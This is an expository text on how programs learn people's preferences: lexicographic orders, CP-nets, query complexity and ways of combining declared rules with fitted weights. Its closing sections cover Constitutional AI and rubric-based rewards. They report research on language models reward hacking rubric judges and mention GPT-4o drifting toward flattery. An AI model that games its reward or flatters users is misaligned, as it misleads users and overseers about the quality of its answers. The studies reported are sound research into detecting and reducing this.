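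A program that chooses its questions well can come close to this minimum. Suppose the traveller compares trips by price, then transport, then time. The program first asks her about three swaps, one for each attribute, and learns that she prefers cheap to expensive, the train to the plane and the morning to the evening. It then asks her to choose between trips that are each better on a different attribute. She chooses the cheap evening flight over the expensive morning train, so price matters most to her. At equal prices, she chooses the evening train over the morning flight, so transport comes second. The program has identified her ranking from 48 possible ones with five questions, and it would need at most six for any traveller with lexicographic preferences.

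*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) shows that this approach takes about n + log₂(n!) questions for n attributes. For ten attributes, that is about 32 questions, compared with about 9,000 to sort all 1,024 alternatives without assuming anything about the ranking.

### Building a lexicographic order step by step

Often the program can't ask anything and has to work with comparisons that somebody has already collected. A *greedy* algorithm, which never revises a step it has taken, can then find a lexicographic order:

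1. Look for an attribute that no remaining comparison contradicts. Whenever the two alternatives differ in this attribute, the winner must have the same value.
2. Make it the next most important attribute, with that value as the better one.
3. Set aside the comparisons in which the alternatives differ in this attribute, because the order now decides them correctly.
4. Repeat with the other attributes. If none qualifies, no lexicographic order fits the data.

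Suppose the program has three of the traveller's choices:

| Chosen trip | Rejected trip |
|---|---|
| Cheap evening flight | Expensive morning train |
| Cheap evening train | Cheap morning flight |
| Expensive morning flight | Expensive evening flight |

Transport can't come first, because a flight beat a train in the first row and a train beat a flight in the second. Time can't come first either, because the winner leaves in the evening in two rows and in the morning in the third. The program therefore puts price first and sets the first row aside. The winners in the other two rows still leave at different times, so transport comes next, and time comes last with morning as the better value. Only one of the 48 lexicographic rankings fits these three choices, so they determine the preferred option in all 28 pairs. Three choices picked at random would usually fit several rankings.

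The algorithm's choice of attribute can't prevent it from finding a lexicographic order that fits all the comparisons, if one exists. Suppose such an order has a different attribute at the top from the one the algorithm picks first. Moving the algorithm's attribute to the top gives another order that fits. Comparisons between options that differ on that attribute come out right, because none of them contradicts it, and all the others come out as they did before.

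### From orders to trees

Booth and colleagues extend the algorithm to the lexicographic trees described earlier, in which later attributes can depend on the values of earlier ones. After choosing an attribute, the extended algorithm can split the remaining comparisons into two groups by that attribute's value and continue with each group separately.

Suppose the traveller chooses a morning train over an evening train and an evening flight over a morning flight, all at the same price. No plain lexicographic order fits, because the options in each pair differ only in time, and the preferred time changes from one pair to the other. Transport decides neither comparison, but a tree can put it at the top and then prefer morning in the train branch and evening in the flight branch. The order of importance can also differ between branches. In an example from Booth and colleagues, a computer buyer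 cares more about a laptop's colour than its disc drive, because she doesn't want to be seen at meetings with a bland black one. For a desktop, the drive matters more, and she prefers black.

The greedy algorithm works for five of the paper's six kinds of tree. In the sixth, the order of importance may vary between branches, but the better value of each attribute must be the same everywhere. Deciding whether such a tree fits the data is NP-complete, because the program may choose a value in one branch that is wrong in another. So restricting a language reduces the number of candidates but can make it harder to find one that fits.

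Trees are flexible, so learning them takes more data. The standard measure of this flexibility is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, which here is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible combination of answers fits some model in the language. Within such a set, you can't infer any answer from the others. The number of randomly chosen comparisons that a program needs grows roughly in proportion to this dimension.

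For plain lexicographic orders on ten two-valued attributes, the dimension is 10. For trees whose preferred values can depend on more important attributes, it is 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, the maximum for any language of consistent preferences. The limit exists because consistent preferences cannot contain a cycle. Any eight pairs drawn from the eight trips, for example, must contain a closed loop, and some combination of answers would turn that loop into a cycle. The limit for the trips is therefore seven.

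Booth and colleagues call the result for trees rather negative, but note that decision trees have a similar VC dimension and work well in practice. A plain order over ten two-valued attributes has a VC dimension of 10, the same as a weighted sum of those attributes. By this measure, a designer who assumes a strict order of importance needs no less data than one who fits weights.

### When answers contradict each other

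One careless answer can make the greedy algorithm fail. Finding the model that gets the fewest comparisons wrong would allow for such errors, but this is NP-complete for all six kinds of tree, including plain lexicographic orders.

An exact search is still practical with few attributes. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, find the best order for every small set of attributes and use these to build the best orders for larger sets. For ten attributes, the program considers 1,024 sets instead of 3,628,800 orders. They tested the method on artificial comparisons generated from random lexicographic orders over ten attributes with five values each, and reversed 15 percent of the comparisons. Each data set contained between a thousand and a million comparisons, and they used four-fifths of these for training.

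Moussa and Liu compared three ways of finding an order. The exact search predicted the remaining comparisons best. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best orders found so far, came within 1 percent of it, and a greedy method that tolerates errors did worst. The test comparisons also contained reversed answers, so even the true order would have scored only about 85 percent. Moussa and Liu did not test whether a weighted sum would have predicted as well.

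We can make a small comparison of this kind with the traveller's 60 choices, to which we fitted weights earlier. She faced each of three pairs 20 times and chose the option she picked more often 14, 15 and 12 times, so a model that always predicts the same winner for a pair must get at least 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 choices wrong. A lexicographic order that puts price first and prefers trains and mornings makes exactly 19 mistakes, as do the fitted weights if the program always predicts the more likely choice.

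The two models give different rankings for trips she never compared. Every lexicographic order with only 19 mistakes puts price first, so it ranks the cheap morning flight above the expensive morning train. The weights give the train a slightly higher score. The order's ranking depends on a single pair in which a lower price competed with anything else. The order also recommends morning flights, against her declared rule, because she compared departure times only for trains. The weights avoid this mistake only because we built her rule about suitable times into the formula.

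### Finding out what a preference depends on

To learn a CP-net, a program has to discover which attributes influence the preferred value of which others. Two swaps can be enough to reveal such a dependency. At the same price, the traveller prefers a morning train to an evening train, but an evening flight to a morning flight. Only the means of transport changed between the two comparisons, so her preference about time must depend on it.

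Usually the two questions differ in more than one other attribute. Suppose trips have ten attributes, and the traveller's preference about time reverses between two questions that differ in all nine other attributes. The program can repeat the first question with about half of those nine changed to their values in the second. If her preference reverses, at least one of the changed attributes matters, and if it doesn't, at least one of the unchanged ones does. By continuing to halve the list, the program needs at most four questions to find an attribute that matters.

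*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) uses this search in an algorithm that learns a whole network. If each attribute depends on at most one other, the program needs to ask about only two swaps per attribute, changing all the other attributes between them, and to search only where the preference reverses. For the traveller's departure time, it might ask about a cheap train and an expensive flight. She prefers the morning for the train and the evening for the flight, so either price or transport is responsible. A third question shows that she also prefers the evening for a cheap flight, so it must be transport. Her preferences about price and transport never reverse, so they take two questions each, and the program learns her entire CP-net in seven questions.

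### Which of these two, or is this whole model right?

Theorists distinguish two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the program asks whether one alternative is better than another. The name refers to whether the pair is a member of the preference relation. In an *equivalence query*, the program presents a complete model and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the person gives a counterexample, a pair that the model gets wrong.

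A user can answer an equivalence query by correcting the system's choice, without inspecting a diagram. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) describes Susan, whose household robot lays out her clothes for evening events. If she changes one item before she leaves, the original outfit and the new one form a counterexample. She has previously chosen a red shirt to go with black trousers. One evening, when only white trousers are clean, the robot lays out the red shirt again and she swaps it for a white one. The next day, the robot asks her about two more swaps and learns that the colour of the trousers matters. The colour of the jacket matters too, but the robot has no evidence of this until she corrects it again.

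Koriche and Zanuttini prove that acyclic CP-nets cannot be learned efficiently from equivalence queries alone, because truthful counterexamples can reveal very little. Suppose a preference is reversed only when ten particular conditions all hold, out of 1,023 that might matter. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. If the program guesses one of them, the person can reply with a case in which exactly those ten conditions hold and the preference is not reversed. This reply rules out that guess and no other set of ten. With membership queries, the program can start from a case in which the preference is reversed and find the relevant conditions by repeatedly halving the list.

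The algorithm uses both kinds of question. It needs at most one equivalence query for each rule and each arrow in the network, plus one more, and at most log₂ n membership queries, rounded up, for each arrow, where n is the total number of attributes. The traveller's network has four rules and one arrow, so the algorithm needs at most six equivalence queries. If trips had 1,000 attributes and she cared about only three, it would also need at most ten membership queries. With a million attributes, it would need at most 20.

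Alanazi and colleagues doubt that equivalence queries have any realistic use with people. Shoppers can't check a model of their preferences, and a shop succeeds if it finds the best product for a customer, even if it can't predict her choice between every two products. Susan's robot avoids the first problem because she corrects it one item at a time. A customer who leaves a website without buying anything gives no such correction, so their objection seems right for most shops.

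Without equivalence queries, the program needs many questions when there are many irrelevant attributes, because it has to ask about every one of them to learn that it doesn't matter. For the traveller with 1,000 attributes, the limit for the membership-only algorithm is 4,020 questions, even if the program knows that each attribute depends on at most one other.

### Choices between alternatives that differ in several ways

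Most of these results depend on swaps, which show directly which attribute a preference is about, but real choices rarely take this form. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning CP-nets from arbitrary comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, just checking whether a given acyclic CP-net agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard, even if each attribute depends on at most two others and the alternatives in each comparison differ in at most two attributes.

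Choosing a network can be hard even when no attribute depends on another. Suppose the traveller picks the cheap evening flight over the expensive morning train, and the program's rules only have to avoid contradicting her. Her choice means that she prefers cheap trips to expensive ones, or flights to trains, or evenings to mornings. Every choice gives such a list of possible reasons, and at least one reason in each list must be true. Finding preferences that meet this condition for every list is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Booth and colleagues credit the hardness result for this task to Jérôme Lang and Jérôme Mengin.

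If the program instead requires its rules to imply every choice, it may learn a false one. The traveller's own rules don't rank these two trips. For a CP-net to imply her choice, a sequence of worsening flips must lead from the flight to the train, and at least one of those flips must change plane to train. The program would wrongly conclude that she sometimes prefers flying when all else is equal, when she chose the flight only because the train was too expensive.

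Dimopoulos and colleagues also give an algorithm that, under certain assumptions about the comparisons, finds a network that implies all of them and predicts new choices accurately. Swaps always satisfy these assumptions if the network is acyclic and has complete tables, so a designer who can choose the questions should ask about swaps. They are also easier to answer, since nobody has to weigh one advantage against another. However, the designer can't learn from them how a person makes trade-offs.

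### How much data a CP-net needs

Alanazi and colleagues calculate how the amount of data needed depends on how many parents each attribute may have. The table gives their results for ten two-valued attributes. The last column gives the number of swaps needed for the network that is hardest to teach, assuming a teacher who knows the network and picks the most informative swaps.

| Each attribute may depend on | VC dimension | Swaps needed with a teacher |
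|---|---|---|
| No others | 10 | 10 |
| At most one other | At least 19 | 20 |
| At most two others | At least 35 | At least 40 |
| Any number of others | 1,023 | 5,120 |

The lower bound of 35 is also the maximum number of rules in a network with at most two parents per attribute. Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes. The same formula gives lower bounds of 63 for three parents and 191 for five, so even modest dependencies need a lot of data.

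The 5,120 swaps in the last row are all the swaps that exist. Surprisingly, the person who is hardest to teach about has the simplest preferences, those with no dependencies. If she always prefers a cheap trip, the teacher has to show every pair of trips that differ only in price, because any pair left out might be an exception. In the worst case, a program that asks only about swaps needs at least as many questions as a teacher needs examples. At four seconds a question, 5,120 questions would take nearly six hours. A designer who wants to learn a CP-net therefore has to limit the dependencies in advance, whether or not the person's preferences fit the limit.

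### Do people's choices fit these structures?

Much of the experimental work uses simulated people. In Guerin and colleagues' program, for example, a customer first states general preferences, such as whether they prefer red or gold guitars. The customer then compares randomly chosen guitars, and the program adds dependencies when the answers don't fit the simple preferences. The simulated customers answered according to randomly generated CP-nets, and the learned networks matched the originals on a high percentage of new comparisons. This shows that the program can recover a CP-net when a customer's preferences follow one. Guerin and colleagues say they were still investigating whether CP-nets can model human preferences. Their score also leaves out every comparison that the original network did not decide, so it provides little evidence about trade-offs.

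Researchers began testing algorithms for learning CP-nets quite late. Michael and Papageorgiou describe *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* as the first empirical study of an algorithm that learns CP-nets reliably and efficiently. In *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data*, Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues (2017) went further by allowing for errors and using real as well as artificial data. They report that their algorithm was effective on both. The algorithm learns a single network for a whole group and treats individual differences as noise. Good results would therefore show that a CP-net can summarise a group's choices, but not that each member's preferences have that structure.

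Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, report promising earlier results with lexicographic trees on data from the car manufacturer Renault. The program learns from a list of products that customers bought, without any comparisons, and looks for the tree that gives these products the best (lowest) average rank. Suppose that of 100 tickets sold, 90 were cheap, 70 were for trains and 60 were for the morning. If the tree puts price first, transport second and time third, a trip ranks four places lower if it isn't cheap, two lower if it isn't by train and one lower if it isn't in the morning. The average rank among the eight possible trips is then 1 + 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.4, compared with 3.3 for the reverse order.

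For plain orders on two-valued attributes, this method always puts the attribute on which buyers agree most at the top, even if it matters little to them. For example, nearly all travellers might choose a window seat when it costs nothing extra, though few would pay a euro for one. Fargier and colleagues add that people may buy something other than their favourite because it was unavailable, because of an advertisement, or because there were too many options to take in. The learned model therefore describes what sells, which may differ from what buyers prefer. Fargier and colleagues also prove that the number of sales needed to learn a good tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, which makes the method practical for products as complex as cars.

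Some models loosen the strict order of importance. Michael Bräuning and Eyke Hüllermeier let several attributes share a level so that a person can weigh them against each other. Other researchers combine the votes of many trees in a *forest*. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (Allen, Moussa and Liu, 2019) describes a prototype that learns trees and forests from people's choices between cars and shows them the result. A large forest is too big to display, so the program groups similar trees and shows one from each group. The user then sees only a sample of the model that ranks the cars, which weakens the main reason for learning rules. Allen and colleagues describe such models as highly accurate, but had only planned a user study of their own system.

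Fargier and colleagues write that lexicographic trees generally represent human behaviour accurately, citing a 1996 article by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. That article is mainly about computer simulations in which a rule that relied on the single best clue did about as well as multiple regression at judging which of two German cities had more inhabitants. This is good evidence that simple rules can compete with weighted sums on factual questions, but it doesn't show that people choose cars or trips this way.

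A fair test would fit rules and weights to the same people's choices and compare their predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. It would have to include pairs in which one option is slightly better on the most important attribute but much worse on all the others, because the models differ most on these. Accuracy on the fitted choices would not show which model is better, because suitable weights can reproduce any plain lexicographic order when the attributes have finitely many values. The best weighted sum therefore never makes more mistakes on those choices than the best order does.

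## Combining declared rules with a learned model

The traveller has now given the program rules she wrote down and choices from which it learned weights. If the two conflict, one must override the other. Designers combine them in four main ways.

| How the rules enter | If her choices contradict a rule | Fits when |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude alternatives, and a learned score ranks the rest | The rule stands | Breaking the rule is unacceptable, and a program can check it |
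| They limit the weights | The weights stop at the limit | The person is sure which option is better, but not by how much |
| They supply a *prior*, a starting estimate that data can override | The rule gives way as choices accumulate | The rule is a good guess, and data are scarce |
| They list what counts, and data set the weights | The rule's weight shrinks and may turn negative | People know what matters to them but can't put numbers on it |

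One system can use several of these at once. We already used the last one when we fitted the formula to the traveller's 60 choices, because we wrote its three terms and estimated their weights from her choices.

### Rules that exclude alternatives

Suppose the traveller's employer doesn't pay for flights. The program deletes the four flights and ranks the four trains with its fitted weights of 2.35 for a low price, 1.50 for going by train and 1.10 for a suitable time. Without the rule, the cheap evening flight, which scores 3.45, would have ranked above the expensive morning train, which scores 2.60. Because the program removes flights before ranking, it can't book one even if its weights are badly estimated.

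That guarantee suits only rules that somebody would enforce whatever the consequences. The traveller's own preference for trains isn't one of them, since she would rather fly than stay at home when the trains are full. If the program treated her preference as an exclusion, it could offer her nothing on those days, just as the early planning programs could recommend nothing when every plan failed to reach the goal. The program must also be able to check the rule, which it can do for "no flights" but not for "no unpleasant journeys".

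Exclusion also limits what the program can learn later. Once the employer's rule applies, she chooses only between trains, so her choices no longer show how much she prefers the train to the plane. If the employer lifts the ban after two years, the program has to rely on old data or ask her.

### Rules that limit the weights

The traveller's rules require p > 0 and t > s > 0, because each rule compares trips that differ in a single attribute. A program can search for the best-fitting weights among those that satisfy these inequalities. If the unrestricted fit already satisfies them, as it did for her 60 choices, this search gives the same weights.

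Now suppose she chose between the evening train and the evening flight at the same price only ten times, and took the train four times. The difference in utility between the two trips is t − s. Without the rule, the best estimate of this difference is the logarithm of the observed odds, ln(4/6) ≈ −0.41, which means she prefers the flight. Under the rule, t − s can't be negative. The fit gets steadily worse as t − s rises from −0.41, so the best permitted value is 0.

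Her rule strictly requires t − s to be more than 0, but programs use "at least 0" because there is no smallest positive number. The program now predicts that she will pick each option half the time, which matches neither her stated preference for the train nor her choices, mostly of the flight. A designer could require a minimum difference of, say, 0.2, but nothing in her rule or her choices determines that number.

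The limit also changes predictions about other trips. Suppose her other 40 choices are the same as before, so s is still 1.10 and p − t is still 0.85.

| | t | s | p | Chance that she picks the cheap evening train over the expensive morning train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 61% |
| With the rule | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 70% |

The rule about trains and planes has also raised p, the estimated value of a low price. The program has to keep p − t at 0.85 to fit her choices between a cheap flight and an expensive train, so when the rule raises t, the estimated value of taking the train, p rises by the same amount. If the rule is wrong, it will therefore also distort comparisons that don't involve planes.

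### Rules as a prior

A prior treats the rule as evidence. The program might start from the assumption that t − s is about 1, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance of choosing the evening train, and charge a penalty for moving away from it. Writing d for t − s, it looks for the value that minimises

−4 ln σ(d) − 6 ln(1 − σ(d)) + (μ/2)(d − 1)²

The first two terms measure how badly d fits the ten choices, and μ sets the strength of the prior. The table shows the resulting estimates and what happens if she keeps choosing the train 40 percent of the time.

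| | Train chosen 4 times in 10 | Train chosen 40 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Weak prior (μ = 0.5) | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| Strong prior (μ = 5) | 0.54 | −0.17 |
| Rule as a limit | 0 | 0 |

With the weak prior, ten choices give an intermediate estimate, and after a hundred the rule has almost no effect. By then the choices outweigh even the strong prior. With the limit, the estimate stays at 0 however many choices she makes, even though the hundred choices are about 7.5 times as probable at −0.41 as at 0.

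This flexibility requires the designer to choose a starting value and a strength for the prior, and a statement like "I prefer the train" specifies neither. The prior also shifts the estimate when the choices agree with the rule. If she takes the evening train 60 percent of the time, a starting value of 1 will exaggerate her preference until she has made enough choices to correct it.

The designer should try to find out why she contradicted herself before picking one of these methods, because none of them explains it. The contradiction may be due to chance, since someone who takes the train 60 percent of the time will still choose the flight more often in about one in six sets of ten choices. All else may not have been equal, for example because the evening trains involve a change of trains that nobody recorded. Somebody else may have booked some of the trips, or her tastes may have changed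 since she wrote the rule. Or she may have been thinking only of mornings when she wrote it. In that case the right requirement is t + s > 0, which the weights fitted without the rule already satisfy.

The easiest way to find out is to show her the rule and the six flights and ask. A program can detect such cases by fitting the weights with and without the rules, and can then report any rule that changes the result.

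### Learning which explanations people find easy

Logic puzzles have been a good test of combined designs because they involve both exact rules and people's inexact tastes in explanations. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) studies programs that explain the solution of a Sudoku one digit at a time. Each step points to digits already in the grid and constraints, such as "each digit appears once in this row", from which the next digit follows.

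The same digit usually has many valid explanations. In one of their examples, one explanation uses four digits and three constraints, and another uses eight digits and one constraint. The first is shorter, but the second is easier to follow, so a program that always picks the shortest explanation would choose the harder one.

Foschini and colleagues therefore divided the work. A *solver*, a program that finds solutions to exact constraints, ensures that every explanation is logically valid. People list features that may make a step harder, such as the number of constraints on rows or on blocks. An explanation's difficulty is a weighted sum of these features, with positive weights, and the solver looks for the valid explanation with the lowest total. The weights are learned from users, who compare two explanations at a time and pick one or say they have no preference.

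After each choice, the program raises the weights of features that the rejected explanation had more of and lowers the weights of features that the chosen one had more of. Suppose there are only two features, digits and constraints, each with a starting weight of 1, and a lower score is better. The short explanation has 4 digits and 3 constraints, so it scores 4 + 3 = 7. The long one has 8 digits and 1 constraint, so it scores 8 + 1 = 9. The user picks the long one. If the program adds 0.2 times the difference in each feature, the weight of a digit becomes 1 + 0.2 × (4 − 8) = 0.2, and the weight of a constraint becomes 1 + 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 1.4. The short explanation now scores 5 and the long one 3, so a single answer has reversed the ranking. The real program rescales the features first because some take much larger values than others.

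An existing method, the Choice Perceptron, often paired an explanation with one that was no better on any feature, which made the user's choice obvious. The new method, MACHOP, requires each explanation to be better than the other on at least one feature. It also favours pairs that differ on features that seem important or that few questions have covered. With simulated users and 100 questions, the explanations chosen by the Choice Perceptron were on average 200 percent more difficult than the best available, by the user's true weights, compared with 40 percent for MACHOP.

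Thirty people then trained both methods and judged the results on a new Sudoku, comparing each learned explanation with the shortest one. After ten questions, they still preferred the shortest explanation in 52 percent of cases and MACHOP's in 25 percent, with no preference in the rest. After 30 questions, they preferred MACHOP's explanation to the shortest one 71 percent of the time, but the Choice Perceptron's only 45 percent. Another 20 questions hardly changed MACHOP's result and made the Choice Perceptron's worse.

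So the combination needs a few dozen answers before it beats a simple declared rule, and until then a designer might do better with the rule. If the weights are badly wrong, the user still gets a valid explanation, but it is hard to follow. The weights can't make up for a feature that nobody wrote down.

### Letting people correct what a model has inferred

A language model can write the list of features instead of the person. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses this approach, fits the weights to the person's choices, and then lets the person correct the conclusions.

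Their starting point is that two options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably does so because she likes small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a statistical model given both differences has no basis for favouring either explanation. The problem is severe when the options are texts, because programs represent each text as an *embedding*, here a list of 4,096 numbers, almost all of which differ between any two texts.

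The method reduces these to a small set of named dimensions in five steps:

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair, which gives about a thousand reasons.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and turns the main ones into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* at the low end and *The Color Purple* at the high end.
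4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options, such as which of two films has more emotional depth. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these comparisons into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts those scores. The program can then place a new option on the dimension without asking the language model.

With ten such dimensions, the program has to learn ten weights for each person instead of 4,096. After each choice, it can show the person what it has inferred, in sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity." The statements cover the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, relative to the usual range. In one version, the person confirms or removes each statement, and in the other, she can change its level (for films, from "prefer to skip" through "indifferent"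 to "love"). The program averages her answers into a profile m, with one number per dimension.

The profile then serves as a prior. Write w for the list of ten weights, and dᵢ for the differences between the chosen and the rejected option in choice i. The program minimises

−Σ ln σ(w · dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − m‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights towards the profile the person gave of herself, just as the prior in the trip example pulled t − s towards 1. The program first rescales the profile to the same overall size as weights fitted to the choices alone, so μ sets how much her statements count relative to her choices.

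Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people decided which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured how well the program predicted each one from the other 19. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to make choices only, a third to confirm or remove statements, and a third to change their levels. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

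| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding confirmed or removed statements to the named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding changed levels to the named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Principal components analysis is a harder baseline to beat than random directions. This standard method finds the ten directions along which the options vary most, but it doesn't name them. The named dimensions predicted slightly better than these directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Their main advantage over existing statistical methods is therefore that people can read them, with no loss of accuracy.

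The gains from people's corrections are less certain. They depend on a good value of μ, which the researchers chose after the experiment and tested on people whose data they had not used to choose it. At the values the program used during the sessions, the gain was 1.8 points for confirming or removing statements about dilemmas, and was not statistically significant in the other three cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set μ for a new subject. The corrections helped most when the program had seen few choices, as one would expect of a prior.

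Participants also compared a summary of their preferences that used their corrections with one that didn't. On average, they preferred the corrected summary in both experiments, and more strongly for films. This was true even of the group whose confirmations didn't improve predictions. Perhaps participants recognised their own recent answers in the summary. A person's approval of her profile is therefore weak evidence that it will predict her choices, so a designer has to test approval and predictive accuracy separately.

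### Principles that produce training data

Declared rules are harder to impose on language models, because nobody can list all possible answers to a question and delete the forbidden ones, and the weights of a large neural network don't correspond to rules that a designer could turn into inequalities. Developers have mostly used written rules to produce the training signal instead.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started from a short list of written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A language model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. The trained model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model judged which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. These judgements replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, but people still compared answers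 for helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons and used it to train the language model further with reinforcement learning.

This design is the closest of the four to a prior. The principles are one source of evidence among others, and no later step guarantees that a particular answer follows them. A few sentences of written principles replaced a large amount of human labelling, but changing a principle meant producing new comparisons and retraining the model.

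Rubrics keep the written criteria in use throughout training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against the criteria. In the simplest version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met, with weights of 1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.

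One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3, or 81 percent. So does one that gives the safe dose but omits the worked calculation and an optional remark. Doctors would not call these answers equally good. In a weighted sum, enough successes can make up for any failure, so a criterion that every answer must meet belongs among the exclusions.

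Even so, rubrics worked better than overall ratings. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, a model trained on simple ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9 percent. Ratings that compared each answer with a reference answer raised this to 31.7 percent, and rubrics raised it to 35.9 percent when GPT-4o-mini read the rubric and gave a single overall rating. This worked better than using fixed weights. Removing the importance labels didn't hurt performance either. Gunjal and colleagues leave learned weights to future work, so their method uses criteria from people or a language model but doesn't learn the weights from data.

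Rubrics can also supplement rewards that a computer can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

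### Models that exploit the rules

The usual objection to rewards based on written criteria is that a model will learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. Similarly, a travel program whose user requires arrival by ten o'clock may book the cheapest connection, which arrives at 9:59 and includes a three-minute change. The booking satisfies her rule, but the rule leaves out something else she cares about.

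Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of three stronger language models check the same criteria as the training judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

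With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. In a typical error, a criterion asked for two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. Such errors come from ambiguous written criteria and a weak judge.

A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while equally strong judges without one preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. This also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, because a test that uses rubrics can have the same gaps.

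*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) offers a partial remedy by leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. Within a step, the same criteria are used to score all answers to the same question, which keeps their scores comparable.

They tracked the training with two judges, a weaker one that supplied the reward and a stronger one from another company. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores on a science test rose to 67.5 percent, then fell by more than 21 points, while the weaker judge's scores stayed far higher. Dropout, which ignored about half of the criteria, cut the fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score over the last third of training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. On the medical test, it raised the average only from 28.2 to 30.1 percent.

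Dropout therefore slows the decline without stopping it. In the science experiment, stopping ordinary training near its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. That requires a judge good enough to recognise the peak, and Yang and colleagues note that theirs cost 20 times as much as the training judge. But they needed it only once every 20 steps, so a developer who can afford occasional checks should probably use them before trying dropout. Human comparisons could serve the same purpose, because people can reject an answer for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

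### OpenAI's Model Spec and unforeseen cases

The opposite worry is that rules apply where the people who wrote them would not have wanted them to. For example, an employer who bans flights to save money has not thought about a rail strike when the only train still running costs twice as much as a flight.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives its rules different degrees of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a few hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, apply whatever a user or developer wants. The others are defaults, which OpenAI describes as a "best guess" at what people want when they haven't said. Context can be enough to change some defaults, such as those about tone, but others, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only if somebody explicitly asks.

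Hard rules correspond roughly to exclusions and defaults to priors, except that some defaults can be overridden only by declared preferences, never by inferred ones. Otherwise, a model that inferred from a user's reactions that she wants agreement would drift towards flattery, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and relied less on detailed rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now rests on five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend. Models should also minimize harm, be open and truthful, help people decide for themselves, and show care for those affected. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most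 of its rules about style, which should now adapt to what people prefer, and added guidance on how models should use past conversations to judge a user's preferences. The model still may not conclude that someone wants a one-sided answer merely because they would like to hear it.

In March, OpenAI argued against replacing all the rules with "be helpful and safe" and leaving the rest to a capable model. It said that intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another, and that people can't debate or correct rules that nobody has written down. It compared the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings on particular ones. That seems right, but a ruling comes after the case, when a rule may already have done harm.

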